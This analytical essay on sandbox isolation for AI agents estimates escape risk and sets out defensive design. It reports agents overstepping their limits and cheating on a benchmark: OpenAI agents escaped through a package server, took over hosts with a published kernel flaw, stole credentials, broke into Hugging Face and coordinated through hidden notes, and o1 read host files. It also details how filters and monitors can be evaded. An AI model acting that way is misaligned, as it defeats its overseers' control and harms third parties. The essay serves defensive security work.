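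In December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models, with their safeguards off, broke through the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra did so 12 times out of 12, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The network had no planted weakness, so the models had to find their own way in. Breaking into a network differs from leaving a sandbox because a network has many machines and settings where a mistake could help an attacker, while Firecracker has a few small interfaces. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol never solved this network, so its generation's failure against Firecracker may not predict how the newer models would do.

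#### A misleading headline

In July 2026, SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* reported that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, had escaped from a virtual machine on a Mac. Researchers at Accomplish AI exploited the Linux flaw to let the agent out, so the escape isn't evidence about the model's skill. Kernel developers had fixed the flaw in mid-June, more than a month before the article, so it was no longer a zero-day.

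It isn't a clear failure of the virtual machine either. The flaw lets an ordinary program take over a Linux kernel, which the Mac doesn't run. It could have given the agent control of the guest, but reaching the Mac from there must have depended on something the guest and the Mac shared. Anthropic has since made Cowork run in the cloud by default, although people who still run it on their own computers remain exposed, according to SC Media UK.

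### Able to escape, or likely to try?

In all of these tests, people told the model to escape. The chance that an agent escapes in ordinary use is

P(escape) = P(tries) × P(succeeds if it tries).

The tests measure only the second factor, not how often a model would try without being asked. AI control assumes that the first factor could be 1, which is why the tests matter for designing a sandbox.

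GPT-5.2 scored only 27% on SandboxEscapeBench, well below the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. But its low score may reflect unwillingness to escape when asked as much as inability. GPT-5.2 gave up before using its token budget in 92% of its failed attempts, whereas Opus 4.5 never gave up early. About 46% of GPT-5.2's attempts also contained language that looked like a refusal, often a request for proof of authorisation.

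That reluctance is welcome in an ordinary product, but a control argument can't rely on it. A model that wanted to escape wouldn't refuse, and a model's apparent reluctance in a test doesn't limit what it can do.

There is some evidence of models crossing boundaries without being told to. Marchand and colleagues describe a 2024 case in which OpenAI's o1, while working on a hacking exercise, found that the host's Docker controls were exposed by mistake and used them to read files it shouldn't have been able to reach. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got around the network restrictions on their test environments, though Yibelo points out that this is different from escaping from a virtual machine to its host.

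Independent tests found GPT-6 Astra exceeding the limits of its task, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI, however, describes the model as better than its predecessor at respecting such limits. Gooding writes for Socket, which sells protection against supply chain attacks and so benefits from alarm about them.

In the o1 case, the model seems to have used an opening because it helped with its assigned task, not as part of a plan to escape for its own ends. None of these reports includes a count of uneventful sessions, so we can't calculate a rate from them. Even a very low rate could matter at scale. If one session in ten million included a serious attempt, an operator like Tencent, which runs millions of sandboxes a day, would face one every few days.

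## What undoes a strong barrier in practice?

An agent doesn't have to break a strong barrier if there is an easier way out. The host may lack a fix that developers published weeks ago, a setting may have switched off part of the barrier, or the sandbox may have permission to contact a less well protected system. All three played a part in two attacks by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, one on another company and one on OpenAI's own systems. Reducing the kernel's attack surface would have prevented only a small part of these attacks.

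### How late the fixes arrive

The companies and volunteers who write isolation software usually publish a flaw and its fix together. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that every recorded Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor flaw became public on the day its fix came out, as did 15 of the 16 in runc. People who report flaws often agree to stay silent until a fix is ready, so same-day publication doesn't show that the developers work fast.

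The long delays come afterwards, when a sandbox product keeps using an old version. The table shows the position in late May 2026.

| Product | Time since it last updated its isolation software | Published fixes it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| gVisor | None, because users install each release directly | None |
| Daytona | Current, because Docker supplies runc | None |
| microsandbox | Updates every one to three months | None, since libkrun has no CVEs |
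| E2B, run by the customer | 399 days | One in Firecracker, for at least 44 days |
| E2B, cloud service | Undisclosed | Unknown |
| arrakis | At least 471 days | Two in Cloud Hypervisor, for at least 90 and 7 days |

Arrakis was exposed to known flaws for less than the full 471 days. Its developers skipped 12 releases of Cloud Hypervisor, but only two of those fixed serious flaws, and both came out in 2026. Worryingly, the delay could continue indefinitely, because the version number is written into an installation script and the project has no process for updating it.

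E2B lacked a security fix, but this may not have mattered because the fix is for an optional device connection that Firecracker leaves off by default. E2B's developers had built newer versions of Firecracker that month, but the default installation still used the old one. One of the newer versions fixed a bug in saving and restoring virtual machines but also lacked the security fix.

A product's design didn't predict how promptly it received fixes. Arrakis, which runs the agent in a virtual machine, had gone the longest without an update, while Daytona, which uses ordinary containers, was current. But Daytona is current only if operators follow its instructions. An operator who instead took runc from Ubuntu 24.04's archive would have had a 2024 flaw that Ubuntu had left unpatched for more than 625 days.

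None of these figures include the host's kernel, which the operator has to update separately.

### From a published fix to a running host

A kernel fix passes through several groups before it protects a host. A developer adds it to the main kernel, and the stable maintainers copy it into the older versions they still support. Each Linux distribution then adapts the fix to its own kernel, tests it and releases a package. Finally, the operator installs the package and restarts the host. Live patching, which replaces faulty code in a running kernel, avoids the restart for only some flaws.

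Januscape, the KVM flaw that earned Google's \$250,000 reward, shows how much work the middle steps involve. OSV's *CVE-2026-53359* (2026) links it to 183 entries from 14 distributors' feeds, 143 of them from SUSE. Any distributor can be late, and an operator depends on whichever one supplies its kernel.

The fix is public from the first step, so an attacker can start work while everyone else is still testing packages. It shows which lines were wrong, so the attacker doesn't have to search for the flaw. OpenAI spent \$1,279 per kernel flaw, including the cost of finding it, so an exploit based on a published fix should cost less. When Trail of Bits tested a model against Januscape, within about an hour the model had written an exploit that froze the host.

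The time during which an attacker can use a published flaw against a host is

window = time to install the fix − time to build an attack,

or zero if the fix arrives first. Suppose an operator takes 30 days to install kernel fixes. If attackers need 25 days to build an exploit, the host is exposed for five days per flaw. If a model needs one day, the host is exposed for 29.

Assuming nine serious kernel flaws a year, the number in UW–Madison's tracker for 2026, and random timing, the share of the year with at least one usable flaw would rise from about 12% to about 51%. A sandboxed program can't reach all of those flaws, so the true figures would be lower, but the operator's exposure would still grow several times over even if its habits didn't change.

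### Out through the package server

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can turn software flaws into working exploits. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never intended to release.

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) called the test environment "highly isolated". The agents had no direct internet connection, but they needed software packages, so they could contact one internal server. It ran Artifactory, a commercial product that fetched packages from the internet and kept copies.

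According to a technical report OpenAI published later, agents first reached the internet through the package server on May 26 and gained administrator control of it on June 26. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym but decided they didn't need to stop the test. OpenAI discovered the takeover only after the agents' heavy use made the server fail on July 4. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warnings.

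OpenAI took the server offline, closed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing on July 7. Early on July 8, agents were on the internet again through the rebuilt server, using a different flaw that neither OpenAI nor the server's maker had known about.

On July 9, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. The sandbox had failed, but OpenAI reports no escape from the virtual machine itself. When one of the agents tried to reach the internet from there, OpenAI's network controls blocked a direct connection, but the agent then got out through the package server. The setup had wrongly assumed that this server's internet access would be used only to fetch packages.

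Between July 11 and 13, agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, because they expected to find the test's answers there. They ran their own code on 41 of its production workers, gained control of at least one machine and copied four private code repositories.

#### Why the agents kept trying

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to look for a way around the rules. An operator can therefore reduce the number of escape attempts by removing impossible tasks and limiting how long an agent may work, though a model that wanted to escape would have other reasons to try.

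The agents held those discussions by leaving notes for one another on the package server. Each agent had its own sandbox, but all the sandboxes could write to that server. This matters for any estimate based on separate attempts, because OpenAI's agents could read what others had found and continue from there, while the agents in SandboxEscapeBench remembered nothing from one attempt to the next.

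### A public kernel flaw on July 19

The attack on July 19 was separate from the Hugging Face break-in. It began in the package server's container, which agents already controlled, not in one of their sandboxes. The agents used CVE-2026-53362, a flaw in the kernel's IPv6 code, to escape the container and take over its host. They then spread to other machines and became administrators of the whole cluster. That day, agents also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

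The flaw was publicly known. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-009 IPv6 Fragmentation Container Escape* (2026) first appeared on July 1, and by July 6 the company had begun releasing fixes. UW–Madison listed patched versions for five kernel series, along with a public demonstration exploit. The agents noticed that their host's kernel had the flaw, found a published exploit and adapted it, so they didn't need to discover anything new in the kernel.

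The attack came 18 days after Red Hat's bulletin. Many companies install kernel updates once a month, so a host on that schedule could also have been exposed. At the end of August, the security company Corgea (2026) judged that fixes were available and most of the remaining risk came from machines that had not yet installed them and restarted.

gVisor or a microVM would probably have protected the host, for the same reasons as with Copy Fail. Red Hat says the flaw could bypass SELinux, which had stopped Fragnesia in its earlier test. A system call filter would probably not have helped, because a package server needs ordinary networking.

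But the barrier would have had to surround the package server. Keeping the agents off the host would still have left them with the package server and its internet connection. Operators tend to put their strongest sandbox around the agent and treat supporting services as trusted software, even though an agent that takes over such a service is then contained only by the service's weaker protection.

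### "Already fixed upstream"

Four days after the attack, Alsawaf posted the model-run triage of 481 kernel CVEs. The triage classed 472 of them as not needing urgent patching, including CVE-2026-53362 and Januscape. One of those two flaws allowed escape from a container and the other from a virtual machine.

The triage's main reason in both cases was that developers had already fixed the flaw in the main kernel. That is true of nearly every new kernel CVE, and a fix in the main kernel doesn't protect a host that lacks it.

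Alsawaf's mistake was partly excusable. OpenAI didn't publicly describe the kernel attack until August, and the advice was still to install these fixes on the normal schedule. The triage also noted that the IPv6 flaw was unreachable on older kernels. But Red Hat had published its container-escape bulletin three weeks earlier, so checking distributors' bulletins would have caught the mistake.

Others ranked Januscape higher. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53359* rates it "Important", and UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* advised administrators to patch "at an accelerated rate".

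An operator who waited for official signals about the IPv6 flaw would have patched it too late to stop OpenAI's agents. According to SOCRadar, which tracks vulnerabilities, the US government's database added a severity score on August 17, four weeks after the attack. The score was 7.8, the same as Copy Fail's. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on August 27, 39 days after the attack. *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company’s Own Systems* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that CISA also listed a flaw in the package server.

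For hosts that run agents, the score matters less than whether a sandboxed program, or a service it can contact, can reach the faulty code, and whether the flaw crosses the boundary the operator relies on. If both are true and the host lacks the fix, patching is urgent. If an exploit is also public, it is an emergency.

By this rule, an operator using containers should have installed the IPv6 fix first, and one using microVMs with nested virtualisation should have started with the Januscape fix. Each could have left the other flaw for later. With a smaller attack surface, fewer flaws meet both conditions, so the operator has to restart hosts in a hurry less often.

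### Settings that weaken the barrier

Daytona's privileged containers and the nested virtualisation in arrakis show how one default can remove much of a design's protection. More often, a product leaves protections unused. Andronchik and Lokhmakov looked for seven Linux protections in each of the five products. They couldn't test SELinux on their server, which left 30 combinations of product and protection. In eight of these, the protection was on by default. An operator could probably add it in another 16 by changing how the product starts, and the last six would require changes to the product's source code.

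OpenAI's mistakes were mostly about access. Many research workloads shared one credential for the package server, so an agent in any of them could do whatever that credential allowed. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference that some service accounts had more permissions than they needed. Agents could change the network boundary that was supposed to contain them. On July 19, they used the access they had gained to set up internet connections that may have exposed some internal systems.

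Cleaning up was also difficult. On July 13, agents stole the key that the package server used to sign its access passes. On July 19, agents running a different model found the key material in a part of the server's storage that anyone could read, and used it to become administrators again. Deleting the rogue accounts wouldn't have been enough while the stolen key still worked.

Settings also change over time. OpenAI warns that several small changes, made over days or weeks, can create a gap even if they seem to have nothing to do with security. A configuration that passed a review in March may therefore have a hole by July. For this reason, OpenAI is building tools that use its own models to attack its research systems regularly. A simpler check is also useful, such as a program inside the sandbox that tries to contact a forbidden address every hour and raises an alarm if it succeeds.

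These checks have to cover supporting services as well as the sandbox. A test of direct connections alone would have passed on July 9, because OpenAI's network controls blocked them.

### When the data leaves and the agent doesn't

Vercel's sandbox is a clearer example of a network failure because the bypass didn't require escaping the microVM. On October 12, 2026, the security startup AIR announced a way around the firewall that limits which internet addresses code in the microVM can contact.

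According to Smalley, the flaw involves the handling of digital certificates, which servers use to prove their identity. Code in the sandbox could contact an approved server in a way that made that server pass data to an attacker. The sandbox never connected to the attacker directly, so the firewall allowed the traffic, and data could leave without the code breaking out of the microVM.

AIR says the flaw appears to have been there for a long time. Vercel told AIR it needed time because it wasn't yet clear how to fix the flaw, which was still unfixed when the research came out. AIR found no sign that anyone had used the flaw but couldn't rule it out. AIR, a startup that sells AI security, described the result as an agent escaping the sandbox, but the agent gains no access to the host or to another customer, so it isn't an escape by the usual definition.

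For AI control, the distinction may matter little. A model that sends out a company's source code or passwords has already done serious harm, and one that can receive instructions in return has a link to the outside. Reducing the host's kernel surface doesn't affect either. An operator can limit the damage by keeping secrets out of the sandbox, since the model can leak only what it can read.

In both cases, the list of approved addresses controls which systems the sandbox may contact, but not what those systems do next. The safest choice is no network connection, with packages copied in before the agent starts. A package server with no internet access of its own is nearly as safe, though agents could still attack it or use it to exchange messages.

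After the July events, OpenAI required all workloads in that research environment to run in microVMs and at first blocked all their outgoing connections. It later removed the package server from the environment. Its new rules bar high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, even indirectly, except through a service that stores copies of internet content. The rules also add two separate layers of network control. OpenAI acknowledged that its immediate restrictions slowed research, and operators allow outgoing connections to avoid that slowdown.

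### One incident in six

The table lists the known cases where an agent crossed a boundary without anyone telling it to, and where enough detail is public to judge the cause. It omits flaws that only researchers are known to have exploited, such as PwnEscape and the one in Vercel's filter.

| Incident | What let the agent through | Would a smaller kernel surface have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
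| OpenAI's o1 reads files on its host, 2024 | Docker controls exposed by mistake | No |
| Agents reach the internet, May 26, 2026 | Permitted package server | No |
| Agents take over the package server, June 26 | Flaw in the server, plus a shared credential | No |
| Agents reach the internet again, July 8 | Permitted package server | No |
| Agents take over the virtual machine around their sandbox, July 9 | Not public | Possibly |
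| Agents take over the package server's host, July 19 | Kernel flaw with a published fix | Probably, with a barrier around the server |

A smaller kernel surface would probably have prevented one of the six, and perhaps two. Patching promptly would also have stopped the July 19 takeover, or at least forced the agents to find another flaw.

Six incidents are far too few for a reliable percentage. Even if they were independent, the 95% confidence interval for one in six would run from under 1% to about 64%. They aren't independent, because five happened at one company within eight weeks and four of those involved the same package service. Counting those five as one incident would leave only two.

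The record probably understates the value of kernel protection, because there is usually no incident to report when a barrier stops an agent. The agents at OpenAI also had an easier route for most of that time, and at least one group used a kernel flaw when it was useful. If operators close the network routes, agents will have more reason to attack the kernel, and kernel attacks should make up a larger share of incidents.

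## How much reduction would be enough?

Once an operator has closed the easier ways out, the kernel becomes the agent's best remaining target. How much of the kernel the operator must put out of reach depends mainly on whether the agent can find new flaws or only use published ones. Halving the number of reachable flaws gives useful protection against an agent that relies on published exploits, but almost none against a model that can find hundreds of new flaws. A rough calculation suggests that a barrier against such a model would have to put all but about one flaw in 9,000 out of reach.

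### A simple model of what gets through

This model is an illustration, not an estimate for any real sandbox. Suppose an agent could exploit *L* kernel flaws with no barrier in the way, and that a barrier leaves each flaw within reach with a chance of 1 in *r*. On average, *L*/*r* flaws remain. If each flaw's fate is independent of the others, the chance that at least one remains is

P(at least one) = 1 − exp(−*L*/*r*),

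where exp(−*L*/*r*) is the chance that none does. The best available value for *L* is the 948 flaws that OpenAI found.

| The barrier divides the flaws by | Flaws left on average | Chance that at least one remains |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 474 | Almost certain |
| 20 | 47 | Almost certain |
| 160 | 6 | 99.7% |
| 948 | 1 | 63% |
| 9,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 94,000 | 0.01 | 1% |

Dividing the number of flaws by 20 removes 95% of them but still leaves about 47 on average. The chance that no flaws remain is then less than one in a hundred billion billion. That chance improves noticeably only when the average number left is down to two or three.

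In the best-documented study of seccomp, filters tailored to individual containers blocked about half of the known flaws. Unikraft's comparison of line counts gives a roughly 160-fold reduction for a virtual machine. Nobody has shown a 9,000-fold reduction for any barrier, and doing so would be hard because a tester would need thousands of flaws to expect even one to get through.

The formula gives the chance that a way out exists. The chance of escape is lower, because an agent may not find that way out in the time it has.

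### Testing the assumptions

A barrier tends to remove or keep all the flaws in a piece of code together. Suppose the 948 flaws came in groups of ten, and a barrier either removed a whole group or left it alone. Dividing the 95 groups by 160 would leave 0.6 of a group on average, and the chance that any flaw remained would be 45% instead of 99.7%. To lower that chance to 10%, the operator would need to divide by 900. Clustering helps only if the barrier removes the code where the flaws cluster. A barrier that removes code with few flaws and leaves the networking code exposed has a much smaller *r* than the number of lines it removes suggests.

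Many of the 948 flaws may also need features that a sandbox lacks, since OpenAI's attacker was an ordinary user with a login. If only one in ten worked from inside a container, *L* would be about 95. But if a filter removed those features from the sandbox, *r* already includes their removal, and lowering *L* as well would count it twice.

Patches reduce the number of unfixed flaws over time, and OpenAI reports that maintainers are fixing them quickly. By the earlier estimate, fixing flaws within six months instead of five years would cut that number by 90%.

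Better models push *L* back up. OpenAI's count rose from 166 to 948 in three months, with a little over twice the budget. Another rise by the same factor would bring it to about 5,400.

| Assumption | Exploitable flaws (*L*) | Division needed for a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| All 948 flaws work from the sandbox | 948 | 9,000 |
| One in ten works | 95 | 900 |
| One in ten works, and faster patching removes nine-tenths of those | 9.5 | 90 |
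| A stronger model finds 5.7 times as many, and all of them work | 5,400 | 51,000 |

In the third case, the chance that a way out remains would be only 6% if a microVM really did divide the number of flaws by 160, but 99% if a filter halved it.

The same improvement is reaching models that anyone can buy, according to Xint's *The falling cost of a hack*. Xint, which sells AI tools for finding flaws, tested seven models on one critical flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The flaw wasn't in the models' training data. The best model from eight months earlier spent 25 hours and \$350 without finding it. By July a model could find it for \$43, and by September one needed 13 minutes and \$4.24. The testers knew this one flaw was there, so the tenfold drop in two months may not apply to kernels. The drop does suggest that an operator shouldn't rely on an attack staying expensive.

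### An attacker who knows the filter

A filter would make escape more expensive if the agent searched the whole kernel without knowing what the filter blocked, because most of the flaws it found would be useless. At \$1,279 per flaw, with one flaw in 20 usable, each usable flaw would cost about \$25,600.

An agent can instead read only the kernel code behind the permitted calls. Docker's default list of these calls is public, and an agent can probe any other filter to learn what it permits. If the filter has removed 95% of the code and 95% of the flaws, the remaining code has as many flaws per line as before, so finding a usable flaw still costs about \$1,279. The filter has cut the number of flaws available from 948 to 47, which is still enough for an agent that needs only one.

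Something like this happened in the Trail of Bits test. Dinaburg didn't know what libslirp was, although the virtual machine used it for networking. The model quickly worked out that the library was exposed and attacked it.

Each flaw takes more work to find when very few are left. The agent may read all the reachable code and find nothing. It then has to search the same code again with a better method, and there may be no flaws left to find.

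Removing the code with the highest concentration of flaws raises the cost more than removing the same amount of code evenly. Suppose a tenth of the reachable code holds 60% of the flaws, as io_uring may have done for one group of attackers. Removing it leaves 40% of the flaws in 90% of the code, so the agent has to read 2.25 times as much code to find each flaw, and the cost rises to about \$2,900. Many attackers could still afford that.

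### Replacing the code with something smaller

gVisor and Firecracker don't just give the agent a smaller part of Linux to search. They put different code in front of it, which can have fewer flaws per line as well as fewer lines. In the formula *N* × *d* × *e*, a filter mainly lowers *N*. A small monitor written in Rust can lower *d* too, and the filter around it lowers *e*.

A small codebase also gives defenders an advantage. OpenAI spent \$1.21 million searching a kernel of about 40 million lines, or 3 cents a line. At that rate, searching Firecracker's 85,000 lines would cost about \$2,600, so its developers could afford to do it before every release. OpenAI's agents didn't read every line, so a complete search would cost more, but a large company could afford even a hundred times as much. The developers can fix what they find before anyone else sees the new code, which leaves attackers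 only the flaws the developers missed.

This advantage applies only to the replaced code. Firecracker still passes the guest's packets to the host's networking code, which is how PwnEscape got past it.

### When layers multiply and when they fail together

Adding a second barrier looks like the easiest way to reach a very large reduction. But as with gVisor's two steps, the chances of breaking each barrier multiply only if the agent has to break both and the two are independent.

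A container may have a restricted view of files, a seccomp filter, reduced administrator powers and SELinux rules. The host kernel enforces all four, so an agent that takes over the kernel defeats them all at once. Until then, any of them might block a step that the exploit needs, as SELinux did with Fragnesia. But if the exploit uses only operations that every container must allow, having all four protections may be no better than having one.

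For a similar reason, Andronchik and Lokhmakov don't rank products by how many Linux protections they apply. gVisor depends on those protections for its basic isolation, while microVMs add them to the isolation already provided by the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. Two products with the same number of protections can therefore offer very different levels of security.

Let *q* be the chance that the agent has a single flaw that defeats both layers. If it doesn't have one, it must break the layers separately, with chances *p*₁ and *p*₂. Then

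P(escape) = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *p*₁ × *p*₂.

With *p*₁ and *p*₂ at 10% and *q* at 5%, the chance of escape is 6%, whereas multiplying *p*₁ by *p*₂ gives only 1%. Making the second layer ten times stronger lowers the chance of escape only to 5.1%. The operator would gain more by moving one layer off the shared kernel, which lowers *q*.

Layers can also fail together because the same agent attacks them all. Suppose an operator thinks a model is equally likely to be weak, and break any given layer 10% of the time, or strong, and break it 90% of the time. The chance that two layers both fail is then 41%, because a strong model will usually break both. Treating the layers as independent, each with a 50% chance of failing, would give only 25%.

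Layers of defense come closest to multiplying each other's protection when they run on different software, and preferably on different machines. If gVisor runs inside a virtual machine, an agent has to break the Sentry, then the virtual machine's kernel, then the hypervisor or another part of the physical host. A firewall on a separate physical machine should keep working even if the agent takes over the whole host, as long as the agent can't log in to the firewall from there.

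### What partial reduction is good for

A barrier that would barely help against 948 unknown flaws can still protect well against published ones, because a regularly updated host has only a few of those at a time. In the earlier calculation, with nine serious kernel flaws a year, a slowly patched host had a usable published flaw for 51% of the year. A filter that blocked half of these flaws would lower that to about 30%, and a barrier that blocked eight of the nine to about 8%.

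Reducing the attack surface also leaves operators with fewer emergencies. When the Copy Fail vulnerability became public, Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounty programmes, told operators whose sandboxes could reach the vulnerable interface to install a fix within 24 hours or block the interface immediately. It said operators who had already blocked the interface could patch at their normal pace after checking that the block worked.

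Partial reduction also makes more attempts fail, which gives monitoring more chances to catch the agent. If an agent succeeds on each attempt with chance *s*, and each failure has a chance *a* of raising an alarm that stops it, then

P(escape before an alarm) = *s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *a*).

If one failed attempt in five raises an alarm, an agent that succeeds on half its attempts will escape before any alarm in 83% of cases. If the barrier cuts its success rate to 5%, that falls to 21%. A crash is one such alarm, but an agent that can build a copy of its target inside the sandbox can make its mistakes there, where nobody may notice them.

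Limits on computation work in a similar way. If a usable flaw costs \$1,279 on average, and the agent is equally likely to find one with each dollar it spends, a session with a budget of *B* dollars finds one with probability 1 − exp(−*B*/1,279):

| Budget for the session | Chance of finding a usable flaw |
|---|---|
| \$10 | 0.8% |
| \$100 | 8% |
| \$1,000 | 54% |

Small budgets probably do worse than this, because a search has start-up costs. But if the cost of finding a flaw fell tenfold, as it did for Xint's browser flaw, a \$100 session would have the same 54% chance of finding one that a \$1,000 session has now. The limit is also less effective against a large fleet of sessions than against a single one. A thousand hostile sessions at \$10 each would almost certainly find a flaw between them, so an operator also needs a limit on total spending and a way to stop sessions from sharing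 what they learn.

In another AI Security Institute study, which Andronchik and Lokhmakov cite, models also kept getting better at attacking a simulated company network as their token budgets grew. The best run completed 22 of 32 steps with 100 million tokens, and the researchers saw no sign of a plateau.

### What official and expert advice recommends

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on August 20, 2026, after several incidents in which agents took actions nobody had approved. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC recommends always running agents in sandboxes. The advice describes levels of isolation, from running an agent alongside other work with no separation to running it on dedicated hardware. The NCSC also warns that agents may find flaws in the sandbox, so operators should use several layers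 of protection and check their settings regularly. It plans to replace this advice with formal guidance.

Network access has its own scale, which Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, describes:

- level 1 allows unrestricted internet access;
- level 2 allows only approved destinations;
- level 3 allows only the service that runs the AI model;
- level 4 allows no outside access, and the model runs inside the sandbox.

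Turner reports that the NCSC considers a disconnected environment with tools downloaded in advance the most robust choice for particularly risky work. Level 2 would not necessarily have stopped the agents in OpenAI's July incidents, because the package server in those incidents was an approved destination.

Level 4 has a drawback for AI control because it puts the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on the same side of the boundary as a possibly hostile agent. The NCSC also advises separating the agent's execution from the service that runs the model where possible, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. An operator could do both by using two machines on a closed network, with the weights on one and the agent's code on the other.

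NVIDIA recommends using virtualisation to separate the sandbox's kernel from the host's, through a microVM, a full virtual machine or Kata, which runs containers in small virtual machines. By that standard, a container that shares the host's kernel isn't enough, however tight its filter. But the QEMU machine that Dinaburg's model escaped would have met the standard. Dinaburg advises treating such agents as an "advanced persistent threat", the security industry's term for a skilled attacker who keeps trying over a long period.

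Another approach is to limit the tasks agents are given. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), which agencies from five countries wrote together, advises that companies "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. A coding agent that works on a company's private source code is hard to fit within that rule. For tasks that do fit, the rule reduces the harm an escape could cause, however good or bad the sandbox is.

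Tests of hacking ability need stricter precautions, because testers often switch off a model's safeguards. For these tests, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November, advises testers to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools and network access, to use credentials that expire quickly, and to practise emergency shutdowns.

In its guidance, the AI Security Institute grades an agent's tools, host isolation and network isolation separately. One of its tests shows why a good grade for host isolation isn't enough. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the model provider's cyber safeguards, and there was then an incident involving GitHub, a code-sharing platform. The model didn't escape its sandbox, so stronger host isolation would have made no difference. The institute says it had never before seen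 risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

### Matching the barrier to the model

The tests so far are enough to roughly match a model's abilities to the isolation it needs. The table assumes the model is trying to escape and the operator has closed the network routes described earlier.

| What the model can do | Example | Isolation that suits it |
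|---|---|---|
| Escape only from badly configured containers | Claude Haiku 4.5 | A correctly configured container with the default filter |
| Exploit many published flaws | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 | gVisor or a virtual machine, with prompt patching |
| Combine published flaws with a few new ones over several hours | GPT-5.6-Cyber | A minimal microVM without nested virtualisation, or gVisor inside a virtual machine, plus monitoring and spending limits |
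| Find new flaws by the hundred | GPT-6 Cyber | A dedicated machine with no valuable data and no outside network, with a microVM on it |

The third row is the least certain, because the evidence on Firecracker is mixed and nobody has published a comparable test of gVisor.

In the last row, the operator does not need a very large *r* because a dedicated machine lowers the damage an escape would do. Expected harm is that damage multiplied by the chance of escape. If the host has no passwords, no other customers and no connection to anything else, an agent that takes it over gains little. The microVM is still useful because it lets the operator check and wipe the host from outside the agent's control. Without it, an agent could tamper with the host and affect later sessions.

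The agent's work still has to leave the machine to be useful. A hostile agent could hide a flaw in the code it writes and wait for someone to run that code elsewhere. Someone therefore has to review the code before it leaves, and no reduction of the kernel's attack surface helps with that.

Dedicated machines suit dangerous-capability tests and a few high-risk projects. A company that runs millions of sandboxes a day can't give each agent its own server. For ordinary products built on the strongest models, the third row is about as much isolation as most operators can afford. They can still limit the damage by keeping secrets out of the sandbox and not running different customers' work on the same host.

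Operators should also choose isolation that could contain a stronger model than the one they run today. They can switch models in an afternoon, but replacing the sandbox may take months, so one chosen for the current model could be too weak before they finish installing it.
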